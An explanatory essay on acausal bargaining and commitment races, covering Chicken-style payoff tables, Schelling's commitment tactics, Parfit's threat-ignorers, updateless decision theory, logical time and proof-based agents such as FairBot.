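# Logical time and commitment races in acausal bargaining

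## What does it mean to bargain with an agent you never meet?

In acausal bargaining, agents that cannot communicate try to divide a gain using only their predictions of each other. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and much of the work on it has appeared since 2009 on the forum LessWrong. In an ordinary negotiation, a party that can commit first may gain an advantage. When agents only predict each other, neither speaks first, but a similar advantage seems to remain, because an agent whose demand is already fixed leaves the other to adapt. If both agents see this, each has a reason to fix its demand before learning what the other will do, even though both would do better if both waited. This situation is called a commitment race.

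### Prediction in place of an offer

Two agents, A and B, are in separate places, and nothing can travel between them. Each has a full copy of the other's decision procedure, which it can read or simulate. If they could talk, A might offer to do B a favour in return for one from B. B would learn from this offer how A's behaviour depends on B's. B can learn the same thing by studying A's procedure, which has A help another agent if and only if A predicts that the agent will help A. B is then in nearly the same position as if it had received the offer. B helps, A sees from B's procedure that it does, and A helps too.

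If A and B each try to simulate the other completely, A's simulation of B has to contain B's simulation of A, which has to contain another simulation of B, and so on without end. So at least one of them has to reason about the other in outline at some point, instead of simulating it step by step.

The more obvious worry is that A could let B do its favour and then withhold its own. The LessWrong wiki entry *Acausal trade* answers that A's procedure would also produce any last-minute change of heart, so a good enough predictor has already allowed for it. The deal depends entirely on the quality of the predictions, since reputation, retaliation and courts play no part in enforcing it. The entry accepts that the deal falls through if one side is too poor a predictor, or too weak to do anything worth having.

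The predictions need not be perfect, though. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) discuss the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. They argue that an agent facing an exact copy of itself does better to cooperate, since the copy will do the same and each will get 2 instead of 1. The argument still works if the other player matches the agent's choice only 90% of the time. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, and defecting 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperating is better on average as long as the choices match more than 75% of the time.

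Many decision theorists reject this even for exact copies. They accept causal decision theory, under which an agent should consider only what its action causes. A's cooperation does not cause B's, so A should treat the probability that B cooperates as a fixed number *p*. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2*p* and defecting 2*p* + 1, so defecting is better whatever *p* is. Soares and Fallenstein reply that this calculation includes cases that cannot occur, in which one copy cooperates and the other defects. The disagreement matters for bargaining without contact because A has a reason to do B a favour only if A treats its own choice as determining B's prediction.

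Copies are the easy case, and the idea that people who reason alike can coordinate without talking is older than the forum. Douglas Hofstadter imagined twenty strangers, each free to ask for a billion dollars, with the money going out only if exactly one of them asks. If all of them reason alike, LessWrong explains, each should ask with a probability of one in twenty. (Exactly one person then asks about 38% of the time, which is the best that identical strategies can achieve.)

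Acausal trade doesn't require the agents to be alike. In the wiki's toy example, one agent, T, values time above all and another, S, values space, and each may find itself in a universe rich in the wrong resource. In a universe with plenty of space, S could achieve much more of what it values than T could. It therefore makes sense for T to run S's program there, on the understanding that S would do the same for T in a universe with plenty of time. This trade involves bargaining because many rates of exchange would benefit both agents, but T and S prefer different ones and have no way to discuss which to use.

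People dispute whether this kind of bargaining ever happens. EA Forum's *Acausal trade* calls it "speculative", and LessWrong acknowledges that an agent might be unable to conclude that any particular partner has a meaningful chance of existing. The argument about commitment races therefore concerns what agents would face if they could predict each other well enough to bargain this way.

### Ten units to divide

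Suppose the gain is ten units. Each agent can either commit to demanding 8 or wait and choose its demand after working out what the other is doing. An agent commits by fixing its policy, which is its rule for what to do given anything it might observe or learn, so that later information can change the policy only in ways the policy already allows.

If both agents wait, they split the ten units evenly. If one waits and finds that the other has made a fixed demand for 8, it takes the remaining 2. If both make fixed demands for 8, the total is 16, which is more than the ten units available, so there is no deal and neither gets anything. The table lists A's share first.

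| | B waits | B commits to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **A commits to 8** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Committing is like driving straight on, and waiting is like swerving.

An agent's *best response* is the option that gives it the most, taking the other's choice as fixed. If B waits, A's best response is to commit, because 8 is more than 5. If B commits, A's best response is to wait, because 2 is more than 0. So in Chicken each agent wants to do the opposite of what the other does, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma defecting is the best response to either choice.

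A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which neither agent could gain by changing its own choice alone. Both waiting is not an equilibrium, since either agent could raise its payoff from 5 to 8 by committing. Both committing is not one either, since either agent could raise its payoff from 0 to 2 by waiting. The two equilibria are the outcomes in which one agent commits and the other waits, and each favors the agent that commits. The even split is therefore unstable, even though it looks like the natural answer.

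The game has one more equilibrium if the agents may randomise. Let *p* be the probability that B commits. A then expects 8(1 − *p*) from committing and 5(1 − *p*) + 2*p* from waiting, and the two are equal at *p* = 0.6. If both agents commit with probability 0.6, neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. But their demands clash 36% of the time, and each averages 3.2 units, compared with the 5 each would get if both waited.

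A cannot tell from any of this which equilibrium it is in. Identical deterministic agents would have no trouble, since they can only end up at 5, 5 or 0, 0 and would choose to wait. Agents that differ can end up in any of the four boxes, and what A should do depends on what it predicts the other agent will do. A simple approach is to treat the prediction as a fact A cannot influence and do whatever is best given that fact. An agent that does this is called a best-responder. This approach is reasonable if the counterpart's policy really is fixed, but less clearly so if the counterpart chose its policy by predicting that A would respond this way.

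### Choosing a policy before the coin lands

What an agent would do in a situation can matter even if the situation never arises, because another agent may act on a prediction of it. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen, carrying out the threat would only leave her worse off, so on the usual account of rationality she should let it go. But if Bob knows she would follow through, he doesn't steal, and she never has to carry out the threat.

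The standard thought experiment for this kind of choice is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that can predict people's decisions, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100. On heads it gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Omega tells you these rules and that the coin came up tails. If you pay, you lose $100 and get nothing in return. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing.

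Followers of causal decision theory refuse to pay, and so do followers of its main rival, evidential decision theory, which tells an agent to pick the action that would be the best news. Both would have agreed to pay if someone had asked them early enough, as LessWrong points out, so both would like to bind their later selves. An *updateless agent* doesn't need to bind itself. It follows the policy that looks best from its *prior*, meaning the beliefs it uses to evaluate policies before taking new information into account, even when later information makes another action look better. It therefore pays despite knowing that the coin landed tails.

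Nesov makes this harder to accept by stipulating that the deal will never recur and that there was no chance to precommit. He leaves readers to decide whether giving up money for a purely counterfactual benefit counts as winning. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* added a second being, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would *refuse* Omega. Suppose one meets No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. With Nesov's sums, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so refusing is better once *p* passes about one third. Other commenters objected that the story puts Omega in front of you and gives no reason to expect No-mega. That seems right for the puzzle as stated, but the example shows how much an updateless agent's choice depends on its prior, including the probabilities it assigns to predictors it never meets.

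Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) turned this way of choosing into a general proposal, which became known as updateless decision theory, or UDT. Dai treats the agent as a program that receives an input (all its memories and sensory data) and must return an output. The world is a larger program, or a range of possible ones, that calls the agent's program somewhere inside it. The agent looks for the output that makes those world programs run in the way it most prefers, without ruling any of them out because of what it has seen. In the mugging, both branches depend on the same output, because the world calls the agent directly on tails and calls Omega's prediction of the agent on heads. The agent therefore weighs the $100 against the $10,000 and pays.

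Dai later revised the theory, and the two versions now go by the names UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes them out side by side. Let *E* be a possible history of all the world programs and *U*(*E*) its utility. On receiving input *X*, an agent that runs UDT 1.0 chooses the output *Y* with the highest value of

EU(*Y*) = Σ *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) × *U*(*E*),

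where the sum runs over all histories and *M* is the probability of history *E* if the agent were to answer *X* with *Y*. An agent that runs UDT 1.1 compares whole policies instead. For every mapping *f* from inputs to outputs it computes

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*),

finds the best mapping, and only then looks up what that mapping prescribes for the input at hand.

An example from LessWrong shows the difference between UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and lets the agent choose between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and if the two choices differ, the agent gets nothing. Under UDT 1.0, an agent that sees heads decides only what to do on heads and has to guess what it would do on tails. Suppose its prior gives probability *q* to its choosing $10 on tails, and it treats that choice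 as independent of its present one. Then choosing $10 has an expected value of 10*q* and choosing $20 has an expected value of 20(1 − *q*), so the agent takes the $10 whenever *q* is above two thirds. Under UDT 1.1, the agent compares all four policies for the two coin results, and the best is to choose $20 either way.

The repair works because one agent chooses both halves of the policy. In the ten-unit game, B chooses the other half, however large a policy A draws up. Abram Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) concludes that UDT offers no conceptual tools for coordinating several agents. Demski observes that in most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium, they learn it over repeated rounds, real or imagined. An updateless agent, however, is supposed to choose its policy before it learns anything.

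### A program that has not run yet

A has the whole text of B's program, so in one sense it already has every fact that bears on B's choice. The text and the input determine the output, just as two long numbers determine their product. But A doesn't know the output until it runs the program or reasons its way to the answer. Until then, A is under *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. A can resolve this uncertainty by computation alone, whereas finding out how Omega's coin landed would require looking at the coin.

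Ordinary probability theory handles such ignorance poorly because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything its beliefs entail. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes a theory of logical uncertainty as an account of how to reason without that assumption. UDT needs such a theory because the probabilities *M* in the formulas above are largely guesses about what various programs would do. Dai simply assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to supply them.

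In the ten-unit game, each agent's best move depends on its guess about the other. Suppose A has only skimmed B's program and thinks there is a 50% chance that B commits. Committing is then worth 0.5 × 8 = 4 to A, and waiting is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5, so A should commit. If A instead runs the program first and responds to the result, it gets 2 if B commits and 8 if B waits, an average of 5. Running the program therefore looks better, provided that B's choice does not depend on whether A runs it.

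That proviso may well fail when the counterpart predicts A, and an updateless agent has a further difficulty because, as Demski puts the problem, thinking longer is a kind of updating, which UDT is supposed to avoid. Yet an agent that refuses to think has to choose its policy from first impressions, and the best available theory of logical uncertainty gives essentially no guarantee about the quality of beliefs formed in a short time. How long A thinks also affects its position relative to B in logical time, an informal ordering in which a decision comes after the computations it depends on, regardless of clock time in their two universes. If A runs B's program and then decides, A's decision comes after B's in this ordering.

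## Why does committing first pay, and what happens when both sides do it?

In the ten-unit game, an agent does best if it commits while the other waits. Negotiators have long used this tactic on people they can see and talk to, and economists worked out much of its theory decades before anyone applied it to agents that only predict each other. The ordinary case is easier to follow because the parties share a clock and it is usually clear who committed first.

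### Giving up one's own options

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Thomas Schelling (1956) asked how two parties settle on a price when many prices would suit both. Whatever price they settle on, at least one of them would have conceded more to save the deal, and the other knows it. Each concedes only if it expects the other to hold firm, and the other's choice depends on the same kind of expectation, so the facts of the case don't determine a price. Schelling looked for the answer in tactics, especially irreversibly giving up some of one's own freedom to choose.

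Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay only $16,000. He could tell the seller that $16,000 is his limit, but the seller knows he would pay more. So he signs an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house.

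The bet never pays the buyer anything and makes him worse off at every price above $16,000, so he gains only because the seller responds to it. The seller can counter by finding the third party and offering a small sum to release the buyer. If the third party refuses, the seller can threaten to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. The buyer could make this harder by betting with many people, because the seller would have to find them all.

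Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining*, which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), gives less artificial examples of the tactic from public life. Union officials stir up their members before a wage negotiation, and can then tell the management that they would lose their posts if they accepted less than they had demanded. American diplomats are in a stronger position when a law fixes their terms and Congress will not meet again in time to change it. In both cases, negotiators gain from having less authority. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling later recalled that he had the idea in graduate school and then saw it confirmed during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

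He compared commitment to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which recognises that two people heading for an accident may lose the power to prevent it at different moments. If one driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the other realises this, the other has to yield. A hardline commitment, meaning a commitment to demand a large share and accept no less even if that means no deal, likewise leaves the counterpart with the last chance to avoid a bad outcome for both.

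### When both sides can do it

Schelling then imagined a society in which anyone can make an offer final by adding "cross my heart". If the buyer says "$16,000, cross my heart", he wins, unless the seller has already said "$19,000, cross my heart". Whoever commits first takes nearly everything, and the bargaining ends.

Now suppose the two must bargain by letter. An offer binds its author when he signs it, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. The buyer may sign on Monday and the seller on Tuesday, before the post comes. Both are then bound to incompatible prices, and there is no sale. The outcome depends on what each knew when he signed, so signing a day earlier does not help the buyer. A party can even benefit if the other knows that letters cannot reach him, because the other's letter then cannot deter him from signing.

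Schelling expected people to see this danger and to hold back from committing because of it. The ten-unit game suggests how much restraint to expect. When both agents randomise, the calculation that gave a probability of 0.6 for a demand of 8 works for any demand *d* between 5 and 10. If B commits with probability *p*, A expects *d*(1 − *p*) from committing and 5(1 − *p*) + (10 − *d*)*p* from waiting. The two are equal when

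*p* = (*d* − 5)/5,

and each agent then expects *d*(10 − *d*)/5.

| Demand | Chance that each commits | Chance of a clash | Average for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 4% | 4.8 |
| 7 | 40% | 16% | 4.2 |
| 8 | 60% | 36% | 3.2 |
| 9 | 80% | 64% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

When both agents commit, they clash, and each loses the share it would have received by yielding. If the demand is for 6, that share is 4, and the risk of losing it keeps commitments rare. If the demand is for 9, the share is only 1, so an agent risks little by committing. Greedier demands therefore make a clash more likely and leave less for an agent that yields. At any of these demands, there is no clash in the two equilibria where only one agent commits.

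Once both sides have committed, both would gain from undoing their commitments. Schelling pointed out that they may still fail to do so, because each way of undoing them leads to a different division. He also noted that a single commitment can cause a stalemate, if one party misjudges the other and commits to a price the other would truly refuse.

### Commitments that may not hold

Few real commitments are fully binding. Public statements leave loopholes, and a negotiator who has staked their reputation on a demand may still decide that the deal is worth more. In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), Vincent Crawford modeled bargaining in which a party can back down but incurs a penalty for doing so.

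The model has two stages. Each party first decides what share to demand. If the demands are incompatible, each party learns its own penalty for backing down, but not the other's, and both decide at the same moment whether to stick to their demands or give in. Dutta (2011) reports in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* that disagreement can occur, and that every equilibrium carries some risk of it if high penalties are unlikely.

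Weak commitments can do more harm than strong ones, as a simplified version of the ten-unit game shows, although it leaves out the private costs. Suppose an agent can only *attempt* to commit to demanding 8, and the attempt holds with probability *s*. If it fails, the agent is in the same position as one that waited. With *s* = 0.5, the average payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

| | B waits | B attempts |
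|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 5, 5 | 3.5, 6.5 |
| **A attempts** | 6.5, 3.5 | 3.75, 3.75 |

Attempting to commit is now better for A whatever B does, since A averages 6.5 instead of 5 if B doesn't attempt, and 3.75 instead of 3.5 if B does. The same is true for B, so the unreliable commitments have turned Chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both agents attempt, both attempts hold a quarter of the time, and each agent averages 3.75 instead of the 5 it would get if neither attempted.

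In general, if B attempts to commit, A expects 5(1 − *s*²) from attempting too and 5 − 3*s* from waiting. Attempting is better as long as *s* is below 0.6. A weak commitment has a good chance of failing, so the other agent has less reason to give way in advance. Above 0.6 the game is Chicken again, and it has equilibria in which one agent attempts and the other waits, so they never clash.

The threshold of 0.6 is specific to a demand for 8. For a demand *d* it is (*d* − 5)/5, so it rises to 1 if an agent can demand all ten units. An agent that gives way to such a demand gets nothing, the same as in a clash, so it loses nothing by trying to commit and may gain if the other's attempt fails.

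*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) analyses a model in which either party can try to make a binding commitment at a small cost. It repeatedly eliminates any strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the other party does, then examines the outcomes that remain. This method assumes less than equilibrium analysis does, because the parties don't need correct beliefs about each other's choices. If commitments never fail, three outcomes remain. One party gets everything in two of them, and the third has a high probability of conflict. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, where q is below 1, only one outcome remains, and its probability of conflict is q².

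The stripped-down game gives the same pattern when the agents can demand only all ten units. Let *s* be 0.9. If B attempts to commit and A waits, A expects 0.5 units, because B's attempt fails a tenth of the time and the two then split evenly. If A attempts too, it expects 5(1 − 0.81) = 0.95. So A should attempt if doing so takes less than 0.45 off its payoff. Both agents reason this way, so they clash 81% of the time. A smaller demand would not protect A, since a firm demand for even one unit is incompatible with a firm demand for all ten.

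If *s* is exactly 1, an agent that is sure the other will commit gains nothing by committing too, and it avoids the cost by waiting. The outcomes in which only one agent commits are therefore stable. They may be unfair, but they waste almost nothing. In another equilibrium, both agents randomise. With a cost of 0.1, each commits with probability 0.98, so they clash about 96% of the time.

The parties are rational and know exactly how much there is to divide. In *Disagreement and Authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) stressed that parties in such a model cannot reach efficient compromises, even though nothing prevents them from paying each other. They concluded that the only workable alternative to conflict is a very unequal relationship, in which one side has authority over the other. This result depends on how the model arranges the bargaining. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*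 describes clashing commitment attempts as potentially unavoidable when the parties can try to commit only before the negotiation starts and their attempts may fail.

When commitments can wear off during the negotiation, the parties waste time instead of losing the whole deal. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models each commitment as lasting a random length of time, after which the party can commit again. In this model, the parties begin with incompatible demands, hold out until one commitment lapses, and then agree. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the division becomes.

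*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta 2024) lets a party's ability to commit depend on the demands themselves. A party facing a modest demand can back down and still get something worthwhile, so its commitment is weaker than if the other side had left it almost nothing. Each side therefore has a reason to moderate its demand that it would lack if commitments were absolute. In equilibrium, the parties either agree at once on compatible demands, or they start with incompatible ones and one of them makes a costly concession after a delay.

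The outcome also depends on how many parties there are and whether all of them must agree. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* considers groups whose members can declare in advance that they will reject any proposal giving them less than some threshold, though each declaration binds only with some probability. If a proposal needs everyone's consent, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only when declarations are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough. Under majority rule every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because the others can leave out a member who asks for too much. Two agents dividing ten units cannot do this, since neither can make a deal without the other.

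People seem to exploit the advantage of committing first less than theory predicts. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlass and Miettinen, 2025) reports experiments based on the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests a division and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. In one version, the responder could first bind herself to reject low offers. This gave her the same incentives as a proposer in the ordinary game, because the other player had to accept her terms or get nothing. Responders did commit, but they demanded less than proposers do. Agents built to maximise their own payoff might not show the same restraint.

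### Threats between people who cannot lie

A demand for 8 units contains a threat to walk away from the other 2. Schelling was most interested in threats that a party would not want to carry out, such as Alice's threat to beat Bob up if he steals from her. A driver who threatens to ram any car that doesn't give way would not want to do so either, because he would damage his own car too. To make his threat believable, he has to commit to a rule of ramming cars that don't yield and sparing those that do, because moving first is not enough.

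Schelling thought that someone who might be threatened should also act early. He can do what the threat would forbid before anyone makes it, or show that he is too obstinate to respond to threats. Showing obstinacy only after the other party has committed doesn't help, because the other party will then carry out the threat and both will lose.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a man whose house is being robbed, a case he named after Schelling. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that the robber's threats can no longer influence him. Taking the drug is rational, although what he does under its influence is not. Parfit used the case to argue that an act isn't rational just because it was rational to become the sort of person who would do it.

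To see where that idea leads, he imagined that everyone is *transparent*, meaning unable to deceive anyone else, perhaps because lie detectors have become cheap and accurate. He also assumed that nobody does what they believe will be worse for themselves. Such people cannot make credible threats. If I threaten to hurt us both unless you give way, you know I won't do it.

I would then benefit from becoming what Parfit called a *threat-fulfiller*, someone who always carries out his threats even when doing so is worse for him. Since I am transparent, everyone would know that I had changed and would believe my threats. If a joint project needed me, I could refuse to take part unless I got the largest share, and the others would agree because refusing would leave them worse off. With a powerful enough weapon, a threat-fulfiller could even enslave the others.

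Parfit's answer is to become a *threat-ignorer*, someone who ignores threats even when he knows that this will be worse for him. A threat-fulfiller has nothing to gain by threatening such a person, because his own disposition would make him carry out the threat and he would suffer for it. That disposition doesn't make him issue threats when he expects to lose by it. As long as everyone can see who is a threat-ignorer, nobody should threaten one.

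In Parfit's case *My Slavery*, you and I share a desert island. You have become a threat-fulfiller, and you force me to work for you by threatening to destroy the island with a bomb. I can't free myself by killing you, because the bomb explodes unless you regularly dial a secret number. But I can become a threat-ignorer. Once you see that I have changed, further threats would only harm you, and my slavery ends. Parfit adds that you had foolishly failed to threaten that you would ignore such a change in me. If you had, becoming a threat-ignorer would not have been safe. My escape therefore depends on which possibilities your commitment already covered when I made mine.

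In an appendix, Parfit considered what would happen if everyone made these changes. A threat-fulfiller gains most when nobody else ignores threats, and gains less as more people learn to ignore them. Ignoring threats only protects people from losses, so it never leaves them better off than they were before threats became credible. This protection becomes more valuable as threat-fulfillers spread. Parfit concluded that it could be better for each person, whatever the others do, to become a threat-fulfiller who also ignores threats, yet worse for everyone if all of them do it. He allowed that nobody would gain by going first if one person's change caused everyone else to change too, but he thought this unlikely in a large society.

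Parfit still thought that ignoring a threat could be irrational. In his continuation of the island story, you unluckily forget for a moment that I have become a threat-ignorer, and you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. I know that you will do it, but I refuse because I have made myself believe that it is always rational to ignore threats, and we both die. Parfit held that my refusal is irrational, since I knew that it would be disastrous for me and better for no one. It was rational for me to acquire the belief, because the risk was small and I was almost certain to win my freedom, but that doesn't make the belief true.

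He also had a more general argument. Suppose that, according to the theory that we should always do what is best for ourselves, I should believe that ignoring threats is rational even when it is worse for me. This belief contradicts the theory, so it is false if the theory is true. If the theory is false, the fact that I should hold the belief according to the theory is no reason to think the belief is true.

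An updateless agent would judge the coconut case differently. If a policy of ignoring all threats looked best from its prior, it would refuse to give in, just as it pays Omega after seeing tails. It had already taken the small chance of an explosion into account when it compared policies. Parfit objects that this comparison shows only that the policy was worth having, and that someone who now faces a real bomb has a different choice to make.

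## What does "earlier" mean when no clock orders the agents?

When Schelling's buyer and seller bargain by letter, they can use a calendar to tell who signed first, but the outcome depends on what each knew when he signed. Agents that only predict each other may not share a calendar, so logical time orders their decisions by what each decision depends on.

Abram Demski's *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018) introduces the idea with a game of chess. You consider moving your bishop, play out the likely continuation in your head, see that you would lose within several moves, and leave the bishop where it is. The losing game never takes place on the board, but your actual move is logically later than that game because you worked through it before deciding and your move depends on how it went.

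Demski offered logical time as an aid to intuition and asked readers not to take it too seriously. He was interested in a formal definition only as part of a theory of how logical facts depend on one another.

### Running the other program

Suppose program A computes for 10 steps and then outputs its demand. Program B runs a copy of A for 10 steps, reads the demand, and takes one more step to choose its own. B's demand depends on A's, but not the reverse, so B is logically later. This is true even if someone ran B in 1990 and nobody ran A until 2020, because B still chose its demand based on what A would demand.

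The number of steps doesn't determine the order either. A program that computes for 1,000 steps without considering A is neither earlier nor later than A. If two programs each run a third before choosing, both are later than the third, but neither is later than the other. Logical time is therefore more like a family tree than a timeline, since ancestors come before their descendants but cousins have no order between them.

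Now change both programs, so that each runs the other to the end and then takes one step to choose. If A needs *T*(A) steps and B needs *T*(B), then

*T*(A) = *T*(B) + 1 and *T*(B) = *T*(A) + 1.

Together these give *T*(A) = *T*(A) + 2, which no finite number satisfies, so neither program ever outputs a demand.

The regress ends if each program limits how long it simulates the other. Suppose A runs B for at most 100 steps and then falls back on a default demand, while B will run A for up to 1,000 steps. After 100 steps, A's run of B has produced only an unfinished simulation of A, so A outputs its default at step 101. B's simulation of A reaches that output, and B responds to it at step 102. A was meant to be later, but it ends up earlier because it stopped simulating sooner. If both limits are 100 steps, both programs fall back on their defaults and neither decision depends on the other.

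When two agents try to predict each other, Demski describes them as competing to be later in logical time. He adds that this isn't always wise, because in games like Chicken an agent in a sense wants to be earlier.

Most predictors can't run a full copy of the agent they are predicting. Demski's example is Parfit's Hitchhiker, a thought experiment in which you are stranded in the desert and a driver will take you to town only if he believes you will pay him when you get there. Once in town, you will have no selfish reason to pay. In Demski's version, the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his research on facial expressions, who decides by reading your face.

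Ekman has never simulated you, but he has seen how other people's expressions relate to what they do next. Your mind works much like theirs, so the same connection holds for you. In Demski's picture, the fact that governs this connection is much earlier in logical time, and both your eventual choice and Ekman's judgement of you depend on it. Ekman can therefore predict your choice without waiting for it or computing it in full.

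### Decisions that depend on each other

Game theorists call two moves simultaneous if each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if the players move on different days. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* uses *strategic time* for an ordering of decisions based on the flow of information between them. It applies the term to open-source games, in which each player leaves its choice to a program that can read the other player's program. No information may flow between the two decisions, or one program may respond to the other's output. If each program tries to respond to the other's output, the result is a loop.

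Strategic time is narrower than logical time because it covers only what the players know about each other's choices when they choose. Logical time also includes facts that are nobody's move, such as the one that connects faces with behaviour. But the same question about loops arises for both orderings, and open-source games show that some loops work.

The two programs that simulated each other never reached a decision, but programs that search for proofs can. FairBot is a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if it can prove that its counterpart will cooperate, and otherwise defects. When it plays a copy of itself, both cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem in logic. If a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself.

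If the statement that both FairBots cooperate were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot then finds a proof and cooperates, without having to run the other.

Löb's theorem in its usual form assumes no limit on the length of a proof. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version for agents with limited memory and speed, and showed that they can also reach mutual cooperation. Earlier constructions had each program check that the other was identical to itself, which Critch calls fragile. Cooperation based on Löb's theorem depends much less on how the other program is written.

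A small change to the program can reverse the result. RaifBot defects if it can prove that its counterpart will defect, and otherwise cooperates. The same argument, applied to the statement that both defect, shows that two RaifBots defect against each other, even though RaifBot sounds more generous than FairBot. Cooperation and defection are both self-fulfilling here, and each program reaches the outcome it tries to prove.

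Other loops have no consistent solution. ContrarianBot defects if it can prove that its counterpart cooperates, and otherwise cooperates. When it plays a copy of itself, a proof that they cooperate would make both defect, so the proof's conclusion would be false. If the proof system proves only true statements, no such proof exists, and both cooperate by default even though they can't prove that they do.

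This case matters for bargaining because the best response in the ten-unit game is always the opposite of the other agent's choice. Suppose two copies of a program each commit to demanding 8 if they can prove that the other waits, and otherwise wait. As with ContrarianBot, there is no proof to find, so both wait and get 5. Now suppose each copy waits if it can prove that the other commits, and otherwise commits. Again there is no proof to find, so both commit and get nothing. Both programs look for a best response, and their outcomes differ only because of what they do when they find no proof.

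*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* proposes giving an agent's proof searcher a list of acceptable outputs in order of preference, so that it looks for the best self-fulfilling prediction first. This would help two FairBots, which want the same outcome. In the ten-unit game, however, each agent would start with the prediction that the other yields, so they would still have to bargain, now over which loop to complete.

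Demski thinks ordinary game theory already contains loops in logical time. At a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best response to the other's, as if each had chosen after seeing what the other did. He leaves open whether this is a flaw in the theory or a sign that prediction really can make logical time loop.

Unlike a player at a Nash equilibrium, who need not know the other's choice, a program in a strategic-time loop has learned the other program's choice and based its own on it. Two FairBots can therefore reach mutual cooperation, which isn't a Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Demski's remark better fits the usual account of how players reach an equilibrium, by correctly anticipating each other, than the definition of an equilibrium.

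### Toy models of logical time

Since logical time has no formal definition, Demski illustrates it with toy models. The simplest is a machine that proves every theorem of some logical system in order, such as shortest proof first. A fact's logical time is when the machine proves it. Suppose the shortest proof that A demands 8 takes 40 lines, and the shortest proof that B accepts 2 takes 90. A's demand is then earlier, so B can treat it as settled when considering its options, while A can treat B's answer as something that might vary with A's own choice.

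This model gives odd results when a predictor uses a stronger logic. Adding axioms to a system can make some proofs much shorter. Suppose a proof of what the hitchhiker will do takes a million lines in the hitchhiker's logic, but only 50 lines in the driver's. The hitchhiker can easily trace the driver's short calculation, so the driver's decision looks earlier than the hitchhiker's own. But the hitchhiker can't confirm in its own logic that the driver's extra axioms are true, so it can't establish that the calculation will match what it does.

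The hitchhiker therefore takes the driver's decision as fixed and plans not to pay. The driver foresees this and leaves. From outside, we can see that the hitchhiker would have done better by acting as if its choice controlled the driver's prediction. Demski says logical time has two dimensions in this model. An agent that can consult arbitrarily long proofs is later in proof length, and a predictor with more axioms is later in logical strength, so neither is later overall.

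He combines the two dimensions using logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to logical statements and improving them over time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines the method by analogy with a stock market. A share in each statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner's probability for the statement on day *n* is the price at which the reasoner will buy or sell that share that day.

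As the days pass, a slow deductive process publishes theorems, for instance every theorem of ordinary arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters by day *n*. Traders look at the prices and place orders. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to work out its orders grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

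For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. For any input, exactly one of the statements "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" is true. If their prices add up to $1.10, a trader can sell one share of each, pay out $1 when the answer is known, and keep 10 cents. It could repeat this on other inputs and make unlimited profits, so a logical inductor's prices must come to add up to about $1, even for inputs on which nobody has yet run the program. Similarly, if there is no quick way to predict the distant digits of π, a logical inductor comes to assign a probability of about 10% to any particular one being a 7.

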